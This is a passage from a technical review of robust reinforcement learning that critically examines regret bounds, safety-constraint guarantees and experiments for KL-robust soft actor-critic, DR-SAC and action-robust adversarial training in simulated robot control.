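The theorem counts the error from approximating the multipliers only once, but an error present in every backup would normally accumulate over the episodes. The sample bound for KL sets cannot hold at small radii. It is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so it falls to zero with the radius, but at radius zero the agent still faces an ordinary learning problem and needs data.

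Ghosh and colleagues tested a neural-network version on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When random actions replaced 20–50% of its commands, its return was about 30–60% higher than that of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. However, this version explored by taking random actions, whose share fell from 100% to 5% over the first 200 episodes. The results therefore support the robust backup but do not test the theorem's optimistic exploration.

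### Do bonuses undo early caution?

Song and colleagues, whose quantile schedule appears in the last section, object that bonuses are largest early in learning, when the agent most needs caution. The bonus can then influence the choice of action more than the robust value does, so the policy the agent runs may not be robust.

In the example with values of 10 and 0, the adversary lowers the estimate by 1, but the bonus exceeds 1 until the agent has tried the action about 150 times. Until then, the agent is more optimistic than one that ignores robustness.

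The bonuses in the theorems are much larger. The bonus of Lu and colleagues includes a term $H^2S\iota/n$, where $\iota$ is a logarithm, multiplied by an unspecified constant. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this term is about $30{,}000/n$ even if the constant is 1. An action's estimate then stays at the cap of 10 until the agent has tried it about 3,000 times at that step of the episode. On average, the agent tries each action only 250 times per step over the whole run, so for most actions the robust part of the backup would never affect the agent's choice. A smaller bonus would avoid this, but the proof would no longer apply.

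How much the objection matters depends on where the agent trains. Lu and colleagues mainly have a simulator in mind, where reckless exploration does no harm. In their December 2025 paper on function approximation, Ghosh and colleagues describe exploration in the real environment and write that the agent must maintain satisfactory performance throughout training, including under worst-case dynamics. They therefore minimise robust regret, which does count the worst-case value of every policy the agent runs.

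This is only a partial answer because regret is summed over all episodes. For the problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps, the total variation bound at a radius of 0.1 is $200\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode's regret cannot exceed 10, so 400 episodes in a row could have the maximum regret without violating the bound. If the best robust value is 7, the floor on total return is still below zero after 800 episodes. After 10,000 episodes it is $70{,}000-20{,}000=50{,}000$, or an average of 5 per episode.

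Song and colleagues' own schedule does not fully avoid the problem either, since it soon produces optimistic value estimates for actions the agent has rarely tried.

### Certificates before each episode

A more cautious agent could use the lower estimates that these algorithms already compute. Lu and colleagues run a second backup that follows the same policy $\pi_k$ but subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. With high probability, this gives a lower bound $\underline U$ on $U^{\pi_k}$. They use it only to tighten the bonus, but an agent could also use it to decide whether to run $\pi_k$ in each episode, doing so only if $\underline U(s_1)$ is above a required minimum.

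The lower estimate in the finite-state algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues would not work for this check. It is computed with the best action at each step instead of the one that $\pi_k$ takes, so it is a lower bound on $U^*$ but not necessarily on $U^{\pi_k}$. For example, a familiar action might have a value between 6 and 7, and an unfamiliar one a value between 0 and 10. The agent chooses the unfamiliar action for its higher upper estimate, so the value it gets could be as low as 0, but the lower estimate of the state is 6. A policy that always takes the action with the highest lower estimate would be guaranteed at least 6, and the agent could run that policy whenever it needs to be careful.

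*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses lower estimates as certificates for the policy in each episode. There, an adversary replaces the agent's action with probability $\rho$, so the best robust value of a state is

$$U^*_h(s)=(1-\rho)\max_aQ^*_h(s,a)+\rho\min_aQ^*_h(s,a).$$

The agent picks the action with the highest upper estimate, and the algorithm picks the adversary's action using the lower estimates. With high probability,

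$$\overline U\ \ge\ U^*\ \ge\ U^{\pi_k}\ \ge\ \underline U$$

in every episode. The user therefore knows beforehand that the policy's worst-case expected return is at least $\underline U(s_1)$, and that it falls short of the best possible by at most $\overline U(s_1)-\underline U(s_1)$. For a finite problem, the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ plus a term that does not grow with $K$ (ignoring logarithms), which matches the lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning.

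Unseen states are not a problem, because the adversary can use only actions that are also available in training. The algorithm chooses the adversary's actions itself during training, so the agent collects data along the paths the adversary would force on it. This is reasonable in the clean simulator the paper assumes, but not on a physical robot. With $\rho=0.1$ and ten steps per episode, 65% of training episodes would include at least one deliberately bad action.

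Early certificates are also uninformative because the lower estimate is zero while the bonuses are large, and zero is a valid lower bound for any policy when rewards cannot be negative. The algorithm runs its policy regardless of the certificate, so the user can use the certificate as a warning of a bad episode but not to prevent one.

### Limiting constraint violations

The methods so far bound only returns. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, also bound how much the agent violates a safety constraint while learning. The next state is $f(s,a,\bar a)$ plus noise, where $f$ is unknown and $\bar a$ is the action of an adversary. In their example, a self-driving car merges into a busy lane and the adversary represents the other drivers, who may block it. If $J_r$ is expected total reward and $J_u$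 is expected total utility, a measure of safety, the goal is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\min_{\bar\pi}J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b.$$

The usual method for constrained problems optimizes the reward plus a fixed multiple of the utility. This can fail here because the worst adversary for the reward may not be the worst for safety. Ganguly and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty $\lambda\max\{b-J_u,0\}$, which is zero whenever the constraint holds.

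The agent learns a model of $f$ with an error bar for each prediction. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the best penalised return against an adversary, assuming the most favourable dynamics within the error bars. The algorithm then chooses an adversary for that policy, assuming the least favourable dynamics. The agent runs the policy against this adversary for one episode, and the new data narrow the error bars.

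Besides robust regret, Ganguly and colleagues bound the total violation over $T$ episodes,

$$\text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{b-J_u(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t),\,0\}.$$

Because the sum counts only shortfalls, a very safe episode cannot make up for an unsafe one. Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the average violation per episode goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the dynamics, the error bars, the policies, the reward and the utility are all Lipschitz continuous, that the noise has light tails, and that the true dynamics lie within the error bars at all times with high probability. The model must also be easy enough to learn that the error bars narrow quickly.

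The guarantee is limited because the violation total includes only violations against the adversary $\bar\pi_t$ that the algorithm chose, whereas the regret compares policies under their worst adversaries. A policy that is safe against $\bar\pi_t$ but unsafe against another adversary therefore adds nothing to the total. The constraint also applies to an expected sum, so it allows rare but severe failures.

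The bound also grows exponentially with the episode length $H$, through a factor $C^H$, where $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics, error bars and policies can change. If all the Lipschitz constants are 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and the factor is about 250 million for ten steps. For the 500 steps of a full CartPole episode, it is about $10^{420}$.

Song and colleagues' objection applies here too. The agent judges safety under the most favourable plausible dynamics, so early in learning it may run a policy that is safe only if the true dynamics are similarly favourable. Yang and colleagues' agent instead uses the least favourable transitions it still considers possible.

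In tests with an adversary, Ganguly and colleagues compared their method with a similar one that ignores the constraint. On CartPole, where the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, both agents came close to the maximum reward. The constrained agent stayed below the cost limit, while the other exceeded it persistently after about 1,000 episodes. In a pendulum-balancing task, the unconstrained agent earned more reward but remained outside the safe region throughout the evaluation. These results show that the penalty works in two small simulations, but not how much the adversary contributes, because the comparison includes no constrained agent trained without one.

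Ganguly and colleagues leave open the problem of achieving sublinear regret with zero constraint violation. An agent that must never violate a constraint needs some knowledge of its environment before it starts, such as the rough prior model that Yang and colleagues require.

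## Approximations and experiments in continuous control

When actions are continuous, as a robot's motor commands are, the adversary's re-weighted sum over actions becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. Smirnova and colleagues therefore approximate their operator and add the approximation to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Some of their approximations only make the worst case less accurate, but one largely removes the worst case's influence on the policy.

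### Soft actor-critic

SAC, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains neural networks as a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q-values. The actor maps each state to a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each motor. The agent explores by sampling its actions from this distribution. SAC stores every transition and trains on random batches of them.

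For a stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$, the critic's target is

$$r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid s')\big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The logarithmic term is the entropy bonus, weighted by the temperature $\alpha$. The actor then moves towards the Boltzmann policy $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ by minimising its KL divergence from that policy. With finitely many states and actions and exact values, alternating these two steps converges to the best entropy-regularised policy, but there is no convergence proof for the version with neural networks.

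SAC suits the 2019 method because its policy stays random, which leaves the KL adversary something to change.

### From the worst case to a variance penalty

Let $\mu(s)$ and $v(s)$ be the mean and variance of the Q-values under the policy in state $s$. For a large adversarial temperature $\lambda$, Smirnova and colleagues use the expansion

$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda}\big]\ \approx\ \mu(s)-\frac{v(s)}{2\lambda}.$$

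The left-hand side is only part of the robust value, because the expansion omits the $\lambda\epsilon$ that the dual formula also subtracts. At the best temperature for a small radius, $\lambda=\sqrt{v/(2\epsilon)}$, the omitted term is exactly as large as the one included, so the penalty is half what it should be.

In the running example, with Q-values of 10 and 0 and a 10% chance of the bad action, the halved penalty gives 8.79 at a radius of 0.01, where the exact robust value is 8.55. At a radius of 1, it gives 6.88, where the exact value is 3.11. Both estimates are below the ordinary value of 9, but they overstate the worst-case value over the ball.

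The algorithm also has to find $\lambda$, which its pseudo-code takes from the dual problem. For continuous actions, the dual problem contains the integral that the expansion was meant to avoid, and Smirnova and colleagues do not explain how they solve the dual problem. The small-radius formula for $\lambda$ would be the obvious substitute.

### Estimating the variance from a gradient

Computing $v(s)$ also requires an integral over actions. Smirnova and colleagues replace the critic with a straight-line approximation around the mean action $m$. If $g_i$ is the slope of the Q-value with respect to motor $i$ at that point, then

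$$Q(s,a)\approx Q(s,m)+\sum_i g_i\,(a_i-m_i),\qquad v(s)\approx\sum_i g_i^2\,\sigma_i^2.$$

For example, suppose one motor has a slope of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated variance is $0.36+0.25=0.61$. The estimate takes little compute because the agent needs only one gradient of the critic per state.

The gradient estimate is least accurate once training has moved the actor's mean to a peak in the Q-values, where the slope is zero. Suppose the Q-value falls off quadratically around its peak, with curvature $c_i$ for motor $i$. The Boltzmann policy is then a Gaussian centred on the peak with variance $\alpha/c_i$. The loss from motor $i$ is $\alpha z_i^2/2$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal variable, and its variance is $\alpha^2/2$. For a robot with three motors, the true standard deviation of the Q-values is $1.22\alpha$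 and an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can lower the value by $0.62\alpha$, but the gradient estimate gives zero for both.

A linear approximation also misses rare, very bad actions unless the Q-value already slopes towards them at the mean. If the Q-value is flat around the mean but drops by 100 for any action more than two standard deviations above it, the drop has a probability of 2.3% and the true standard deviation of the Q-value is 14.9. The slope at the mean is zero, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the agent is again no more cautious.

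### Does the penalty change the policy?

The approximate operator subtracts a penalty $c(s)=v(s)/(2\lambda)$ from the value of the current state. For a fixed policy and penalty, this is the same as lowering the reward by $c(s)$ at every step, and the fixed point is

$$U(s)=V^\pi(s)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The agent therefore pays the penalty in every state along its path.

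Smirnova and colleagues put the penalty into the reward in another way, called potential-based shaping. They choose a function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward with

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi(s)=-c(s)$. They cite a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) to equate this with the penalised operator. For the two to agree, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ would have to equal $\Phi(s)$ on average, and in general it does not.

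Adding up the shaping terms along a path shows the difference. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, one step later. With the discounting, the two cancel exactly, so only the term for the first state remains:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)=c(s_0).$$

The shaped value is therefore $V^\pi(s)+c(s)$, which is higher than the ordinary value. Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change. The Boltzmann policy does not change either, because it depends only on differences between Q-values. With a fixed potential, the robust agent and an ordinary SAC agent have the same optimal policy.

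Suppose an agent can settle in a delicate state, where it earns 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step, or in a steady state, where it earns 0.8 with no penalty. With $\gamma=0.9$, the operator values them at $9-2=7$ and 8, so the agent picks the steady state. Under shaping, the bonus for being in the delicate state cancels the penalty for entering it, so the agent picks the delicate state, just as it would without a penalty.

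The sign of $\lambda$ is also inconsistent. The text requires a negative $\lambda$ to discourage variance, but the dual problem that the algorithm solves returns a positive one. Following the pseudo-code literally gives a shaped value of $V^\pi(s)-c(s)$. This is at least below the ordinary value, but it subtracts the penalty only once instead of at every step, and the optimal policy is unchanged.

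In practice, the algorithm can still affect learning because the potential depends on the critic, the actor and the visit counts, which all change during training. After each change, the critic's values are out of date. Until further training corrects them, they are too high for actions that lead to states whose potential has recently risen.

The cancellation can also fail at the end of an episode. Episodes in the simulated tasks used here end when the robot falls, as *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes. Unless the implementation sets the potential to zero in the final state, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains after $T$ steps. With the intended sign, this term is an extra penalty for falling in a state with high variance. The pseudo-code does not treat final states separately.

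Finally, the pseudo-code divides both variances by the current state's $\lambda$, whereas a true potential would divide each variance by its own state's $\lambda$. Suppose the Q-values have a standard deviation of 1 in one state and 3 in the next, both states have a radius of 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. With the small-radius formula for $\lambda$ and the intended sign, the mismatch adds $-3.8$ to the reward for moving to the second state and $+0.4$ for moving back. The agent would therefore become somewhat reluctant to enter states where its actions matter more, whereas with the literal sign it would learn to seek them out.

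These side effects might make an agent more careful, but none of them gives a lower bound on its return. The simplest fix is to subtract $c(s)$ from the reward directly, as the operator does.

### Can the radius shrink?

The 2019 algorithm sets the radius to $\epsilon(s)=n(s)^{-1/2}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. A continuous state never recurs exactly, so Smirnova and colleagues divide each of the state's $d$ dimensions into ten equal bins and count visits to each of the $10^d$ combinations of bins.

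The experiments used two simulated robots in the PyBullet physics simulator, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. According to *Frustratingly Easy Regularization on Representation Can Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the state has 15 dimensions for Hopper and 22 for Walker2D. A grid with ten intervals per dimension would therefore have $10^{15}$ cells for Hopper and $10^{22}$ for Walker2D.

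Many of these cells are unreachable. The state described in *Learning to Locomote* includes the angle and speed of each joint and a binary contact signal for each foot. Each contact signal can fill only two bins. Both robots move in a vertical plane, so the sideways velocity and the sine and cosine of the angle to the target hardly vary. About $2\times10^{11}$ cells remain for Hopper and $4\times10^{17}$ for Walker2D.

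The convergence theorem is useless at this scale because its bound on the largest radius falls below 1 only when there are more rounds than cells. At the simulator's 60 control steps per second and one round per step, reaching that point in Hopper would take half a million years with $10^{15}$ cells, or about a century with the smaller cell count.

In practice, the radius depends on how many cells the robot actually enters. A cell needs 100 visits to bring its radius down to 0.1, so a million training steps are enough for at most 10,000 cells. If Hopper used only two bins in each of its eleven varying dimensions, it would enter about 4,000 cells and visit each an average of 244 times, giving a radius of about 0.06. With three bins per dimension, the average falls to 2.8 visits and the radius rises to 0.6. For Walker2D, even two bins per dimension give an average of only 1.9 visits and a radius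 of 0.72.

A settled gait repeats the same movements, so the radius could shrink along it. During exploration, however, each new gait or stumble takes the robot into cells it has never entered, where the radius starts at 1. The robot would be cautious in unfamiliar postures, which is sensible, but its caution would have little to do with the critic's accuracy, because a neural network also learns about a cell from data in neighbouring cells. The variance approximation is also worst when the radius is near 1.

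Smirnova and colleagues describe their agent as cautious in the short term and optimistic in the long run. They do not report the visit counts that determine whether it ever reached the optimistic phase. They leave the choice of a better state representation to future work.

### The 2019 results

They compared their algorithm with ordinary SAC on Hopper and Walker2D, which they chose because results there vary most during training. They trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and tested the final policies over 100 trajectories. The table gives the change relative to SAC.

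| Measure | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.7% ± 89 | −0.4% ± 48 |
| Standard deviation of return | −76% ± 21 | −78% ± 48 |
| Average episode length | +8% ± 82 | +4.8% ± 89 |
| Standard deviation of episode length | −76% ± 13 | −77% ± 42 |

The robust agents behaved much more consistently. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that this did not lower average return, but their error ranges, which they do not define, are too wide to support that. If the ranges are standard deviations over the five seeds, the 95% interval for the change in Hopper's average return extends about 110 percentage points in each direction, so the robust agent could have lost most of its return or doubled it. By the same calculation, the intervals for the change in the standard deviation of return extend 26 points for Hopper and 60 for Walker2D, so the standard deviation probably fell in both tasks.

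If the average return is unchanged, a smaller spread limits bad episodes. For example, if the standard deviation falls by 76%, from 400 to 96, then by Cantelli's inequality the chance of a return at least 500 below the average is at most 3.6%, compared with at most 39% before. If the average falls too, this advantage can disappear. A robot that never moves, or that falls over at the same moment in every episode, has returns with a standard deviation near zero. In *Learning to Locomote*, a Walker2D agent that received too large a bonus for staying upright learned to balance without stepping forward.

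Smirnova and colleagues also tested the agents throughout training, running five trajectories each time. They sampled actions from the policy, as SAC does when it explores, so these tests fairly reflect behaviour during learning. The standard deviation of return was again much lower than for SAC, and the average was similar. The upper end of the range of returns was also clearly lower, and they took this as confirmation of their safety guarantee.

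The upper edge is lower because the best results were worse. For safety, the lower edge matters more, along with how often and how hard the robot fell, which they did not measure. Their guarantee is also about value estimates, so a direct test would compare the critic's estimate in each state with the return the agent then gets.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the greater consistency. Since shaping with a fixed potential would leave the optimal policy unchanged, the cause must be the changing potential, the treatment of final states, the mismatched $\lambda$ or some other effect on training. Comparing the method with a direct penalty $c(s)$, a constant radius or ordinary SAC at a lower temperature would help to separate these. Smirnova and colleagues tried only one setting of the radius schedule. They note that the robust agents' movements look slower and less abrupt in videos, which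 would suit a physical robot whatever the cause.

### DR-SAC with uncertain dynamics

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, gave nearly the same name to a method that solves a different problem, as they point out. Their method considers the worst case over transition models. Their agent learns offline from a fixed dataset, without exploring, and aims for a policy that still works when the real environment differs from the one that produced the data.

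Around the nominal next-state distribution $\hat p_{s,a}$ of each state-action pair, they place a KL ball of radius $\epsilon$. The robust operator for SAC is

$$(T^\pi_\epsilon Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p_{s,a})\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The entropy bonus in $V$ comes from the agent's own policy, so the adversary cannot get a bonus by acting more randomly, as it can in the entropy-regularised scheme of 2019. The actor then moves towards the Boltzmann policy for these robust Q-values. Cui and colleagues prove that no robust Q-value decreases from one round to the next, and that the policies converge to the robust optimum. The proof requires a finite number of actions, but the practical algorithm uses continuous actions.

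As in the other KL methods, a dual formula reduces the minimum to a search over one multiplier $\beta$. A large dataset would need a separate search for every state-action pair, so the method trains a neural network $g(s,a)$, which outputs the multiplier, to maximise the dual objective averaged over the dataset. If $g$ is poorly trained, its wrong multipliers only make the values too pessimistic, which is the safer error, as with $\lambda$ in the 2019 method.

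The other obstacle is that in a continuous space the dataset contains only one next state for each state-action pair, so a KL adversary has nothing to re-weight. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data. Given a state and an action, the VAE generates several possible next states for the adversary to re-weight.

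### Results under changed conditions

The experiments used five simulated tasks. Each dataset had a million transitions, collected by an already trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. Every algorithm trained only under the original conditions and was then tested with changed physics, noisy observations or some of the agent's actions replaced with random ones.

| Task | Change | Result |
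|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Cartpole | Observation noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% better than SAC |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | Average score of 240, all others below 180 |
| LunarLander | Engine power reduced by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's average score |
| HalfCheetah | Damping of the back leg changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, while SAC fell below 5,950 |

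In the fifth task, a robot arm called Reacher has to touch a target. DR-SAC did best at every level of observation noise, and it clearly outperformed SAC when the joints became stiffer.

The 9.8-fold gain reported in the paper's abstract is a poor measure of the improvement, because LunarLander scores can be negative and a baseline close to zero can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The lead of at least 60 points at a 20% change in engine power is more informative. In HalfCheetah, the most complex of the tasks, the advantage over SAC was about 6% when damping changed and at most about 10% when the front leg's stiffness changed.

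DR-SAC did not produce more consistent scores than SAC in Reacher. When joint damping was two to six times its normal value, the standard deviation of DR-SAC's scores was within about 1% of SAC's. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data, had a smaller standard deviation at each of these damping levels.

The comparison also favours DR-SAC in some ways. Cui and colleagues chose its radius separately for each task, from up to ten candidates, by how well the agents performed. The chosen radii range from 0.2 in Reacher and HalfCheetah to 0.75 in Cartpole. A user who does not know how the real environment will differ cannot choose the radius this way. They also used the same numerical radius for the main robust competitor, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), although RFQI uses total variation and DR-SAC uses KL divergence. At a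 radius of 0.75, a total variation set lets the adversary move 75% of the probability, while a KL set allows at most 61%.

RFQI also performed badly in the unmodified Pendulum and HalfCheetah environments, so it is missing from those comparisons. Cui and colleagues suggest that the data may be responsible, since RFQI's implementation favours actions close to those of the policy that collected the data, and that policy acted at random much of the time. Each result is an average over 50 test episodes, but the paper does not report how many independent training runs were used, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed.

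### Where the robustness comes from

Most of these simulators are deterministic, so a KL ball around the exact model contains only that model, as in the curriculum experiments of Satheesh and colleagues. The model of a longer pendulum lies outside the ball at any radius, so the theory's guarantees do not cover the changed task. With the exact model, DR-SAC would be the same as ordinary SAC.

The penalty must then come from the spread of the next states that the VAE generates. For a small radius, the backup falls by about $\gamma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times the standard deviation of $V$ over these states. At Pendulum's radius of 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1. The agent learns to avoid situations in which a small error in the predicted state would change the value a lot. This could well help with a changed pendulum or noisy sensors, but how much it helps depends on the VAE's imprecision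 as much as on the radius.

The ablations, in which Cui and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, are consistent with this reading. In Pendulum, they tried from 1 to 50 latent variables, the random inputs that the VAE uses to generate varied outputs. They report that DR-SAC kept its advantage over SAC with 5 to 20, and they call it largely insensitive to this choice. With normalizing flows, another kind of generative model, training was unstable even in the unchanged Pendulum task. Diffusion models worked about as well as the VAE but took at least 4.5 times as long.

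Solving for the multiplier exactly brought no clear benefit. In Pendulum it took 260 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the network $g$ and 1.7 for ordinary SAC. The version with $g$ did about as well, and better when the pendulum's length changed by less than 30%. The accuracy of the worst case therefore doesn't seem to be the most important factor. The ablations don't include a version with the same generated states and a radius of zero, which would separate the effect of the adversary from that of the VAE.

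The network for the multiplier keeps DR-SAC's training time manageable. In Cartpole, LunarLander and Reacher, DR-SAC trained for 2 to 2.5 times as long as SAC, while RFQI needed 5 to 23 times as long as DR-SAC. Most of the difference between RFQI and DR-SAC comes from the number of optimisation steps per update, which is 1,000 for RFQI and 5 for DR-SAC. When Cui and colleagues gave RFQI fewer steps, its performance dropped even in an unchanged environment.

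Performance also depends on which policy collected the data. On Pendulum data from a policy trained with another algorithm, TD3, ordinary SAC with a separate network for state values quickly reached an average score of about −150. Without that network, its score fluctuated and never rose above −200. The network made little difference on data from a SAC policy, but Cui and colleagues kept it in DR-SAC because it helped on the TD3 data.

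They also derive a bound on how far errors in the learned dynamics can lower the policy's robust value. The bound contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\underline\beta}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\underline\beta$ is at most 1/2. With rewards up to 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 from the experiments, $V_{\max}$ is at least 100, so $e^{V_{\max}/\underline\beta}$ is at least $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. This makes the bound vacuous for any realistic dynamics model.

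The KL set does not account for missing data either. Its radius is the same for a state-action pair with thousands of similar examples in the dataset as for one with none, where the VAE may assign high probability to the wrong next states. DR-SAC's protection against unreliable estimates comes mainly from training two to five critics and using their lowest estimate, as the SAC baseline also does.

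Offline training lets a robot avoid exploring in the real world only if its training data comes from earlier exploration. The datasets in these experiments came from policies that took up to half of their actions at random, which is harmless in simulation but could damage real hardware. Safer data, such as recordings of a careful human operator, would contain few bad actions, so the agent would have to estimate their consequences from little evidence. DR-SAC could still provide a starting policy that tolerates some change in the environment, but further exploration would need its own safeguards.

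## Distributional and adversarial robustness compared

The KL adversary of Smirnova and colleagues re-weights the agent's action probabilities in a calculation but never acts on the robot. Other researchers train agents against an opponent that does interfere. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set this up as a zero-sum game between two learning agents. The reward and the next state depend on both agents' actions, and the adversary tries to minimise the discounted reward that the protagonist tries to maximise. In simulated control tasks, the adversary applies forces that push the robot off balance. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the adversary's purpose as finding "hard examples", the trajectories that lead to the worst rewards.

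This is adversarial robustness, and it differs from the distributional kind on four points.

| | Distributional | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The probabilities of actions, observations or next states | The individual action, observation or force at each step |
| Allowed set | Every distribution within a radius of a reference | Every perturbation within a size limit |
| Finding the worst case | Usually a dual formula with one unknown | Usually a trained opponent or a gradient search |
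| Guarantee | A lower bound on expected return if the truth lies in the set | A return against the strongest opponent within the limit, if the search finds that opponent |

For example, a robot's motor commands may go wrong. A distributional method assumes that bad commands come up more often than the agent expects. An adversarial method might assume that every command can be off by 5% in the most harmful direction.

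### An opponent at the controls

Tessler and colleagues founded action-robust control in 2019 by letting the opponent act through the agent's own controls. In their first model, the opponent's action replaces the agent's with probability $\rho$ at every step, as when someone suddenly pushes the robot. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the opponent $\bar\pi$, the executed actions follow the mixture $(1-\rho)\pi+\rho\bar\pi$. Since $\bar\pi$ can be any policy, this is a contamination set like that of Wang and Zou, but around the policy instead of the transition model. The worst opponent always takes the action with the lowest Q-value, so

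$$(T^\pi_\rho V)(s)=(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_V(s,a)+\rho\min_aQ_V(s,a).$$

In the running example, where the policy takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 otherwise, $\rho=0.1$ lowers the value from 9 to 8.1. If the policy always takes the good action, the value falls from 10 to 9, whereas a KL ball leaves it at 10 at every radius. The contamination set includes actions that the policy never takes, so even a deterministic agent is cautious. At $\rho=0.3$, the state is worth at most 7, so the agent prefers a state where both actions are worth 8. However, because the minimum runs over every available action, the set also includes actions that no real fault would produce.

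The agent's choice and the opponent's choice enter this backup as separate terms, and Tessler and colleagues prove that neither player needs to randomise to play optimally. In their policy iteration, the agent finds its best policy against the current opponent, and the opponent then takes one greedy step. The distance to the equilibrium value shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ each round. In another version, the opponent moves only a fraction $h$ of the way to its new policy, and the factor becomes $1-h+\gamma h$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $h=0.1$, the factor is 0.99, so the algorithm needs about ten times as many rounds, but Tessler and colleagues expect it to be less sensitive to errors.

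In the second model, the opponent adds noise to the agent's command $a$ through its own command $\bar a$, and the robot executes $u=(1-\rho)a+\rho\bar a$. This resembles a constant disturbance, such as extra weight. The best policy may have to be random. Suppose commands range from $-1$ to 1, $\rho=1/2$, and the reward is $|u|$, as for a robot that has to steer around an obstacle on either side. If the agent is predictable, the opponent can answer any command $a$ with $-a$, so the agent earns nothing. An agent that picks 1 or $-1$ with equal chance earns 1/2 on average against every opponent that can't see its choice first.

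Tessler and colleagues tested both models by adding an opponent network to DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that learns deterministic policies. On Hopper, they tried takeover probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2, with five random seeds per setting, and tested the final policies without an opponent on robots with masses not seen in training. Probabilities of 0.1 to 0.15 worked best. The noise model was often competitive, but small changes to its settings could alter the results radically. On most other simulated robots, both models beat standard DDPG even without disturbances. On a pole-balancing task, the takeover model did worse, possibly because the opponent was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

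During this training, the robot executes the opponent's bad commands. Tessler and colleagues therefore also tried collecting data with only the agent's own actions and using the opponent only in the updates. The noise model kept most of its advantage, but the takeover model also needed the bad actions in its training data. This makes the takeover model harder to use on a physical robot, although it is the more dependable of the two.

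### How the cost grows with the number of motors

A KL ball and a limit on each command respond very differently to the number of motors. Suppose a policy draws commands for $K$ motors from independent Gaussians with means $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the Q-value is linear with the same slope $g$ for every motor:

$$Q(a)=Q(m)+g\sum_{i=1}^K(a_i-m_i).$$

As with a single motor, the KL adversary leaves the standard deviations alone and shifts the means, here by the same amount $d$ for every motor. The divergence between the two Gaussians is $Kd^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Setting it equal to the radius $\epsilon$ gives $d=\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon/K}$, so the expected Q-value falls by

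$$Kgd=g\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon K}.$$

An opponent that can move every command by up to $\eta$ lowers each one by the full $\eta$, for a total loss of $\eta gK$, where $K$ is the number of motors and $g$ is the loss per unit decrease in one command. The other adversary's loss grows with $\sqrt{K}$ instead. A standard simulated humanoid has 17 motors, which multiplies the first opponent's one-motor loss by 17 and the other's by $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$. If the two are equally harmful with one motor, the first therefore does about four times as much damage with 17.

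The KL adversary has one budget for all motors. At a radius of $\epsilon=0.02$, it can shift a single motor's mean by 0.2 standard deviations, but if it shifts 17 motors equally, each moves by only 0.05. Allowing shifts of 0.2 in all 17 would require a radius 17 times as large, or 0.34. A radius that protects a robot with few motors well may therefore offer much less protection per motor on a robot with many.

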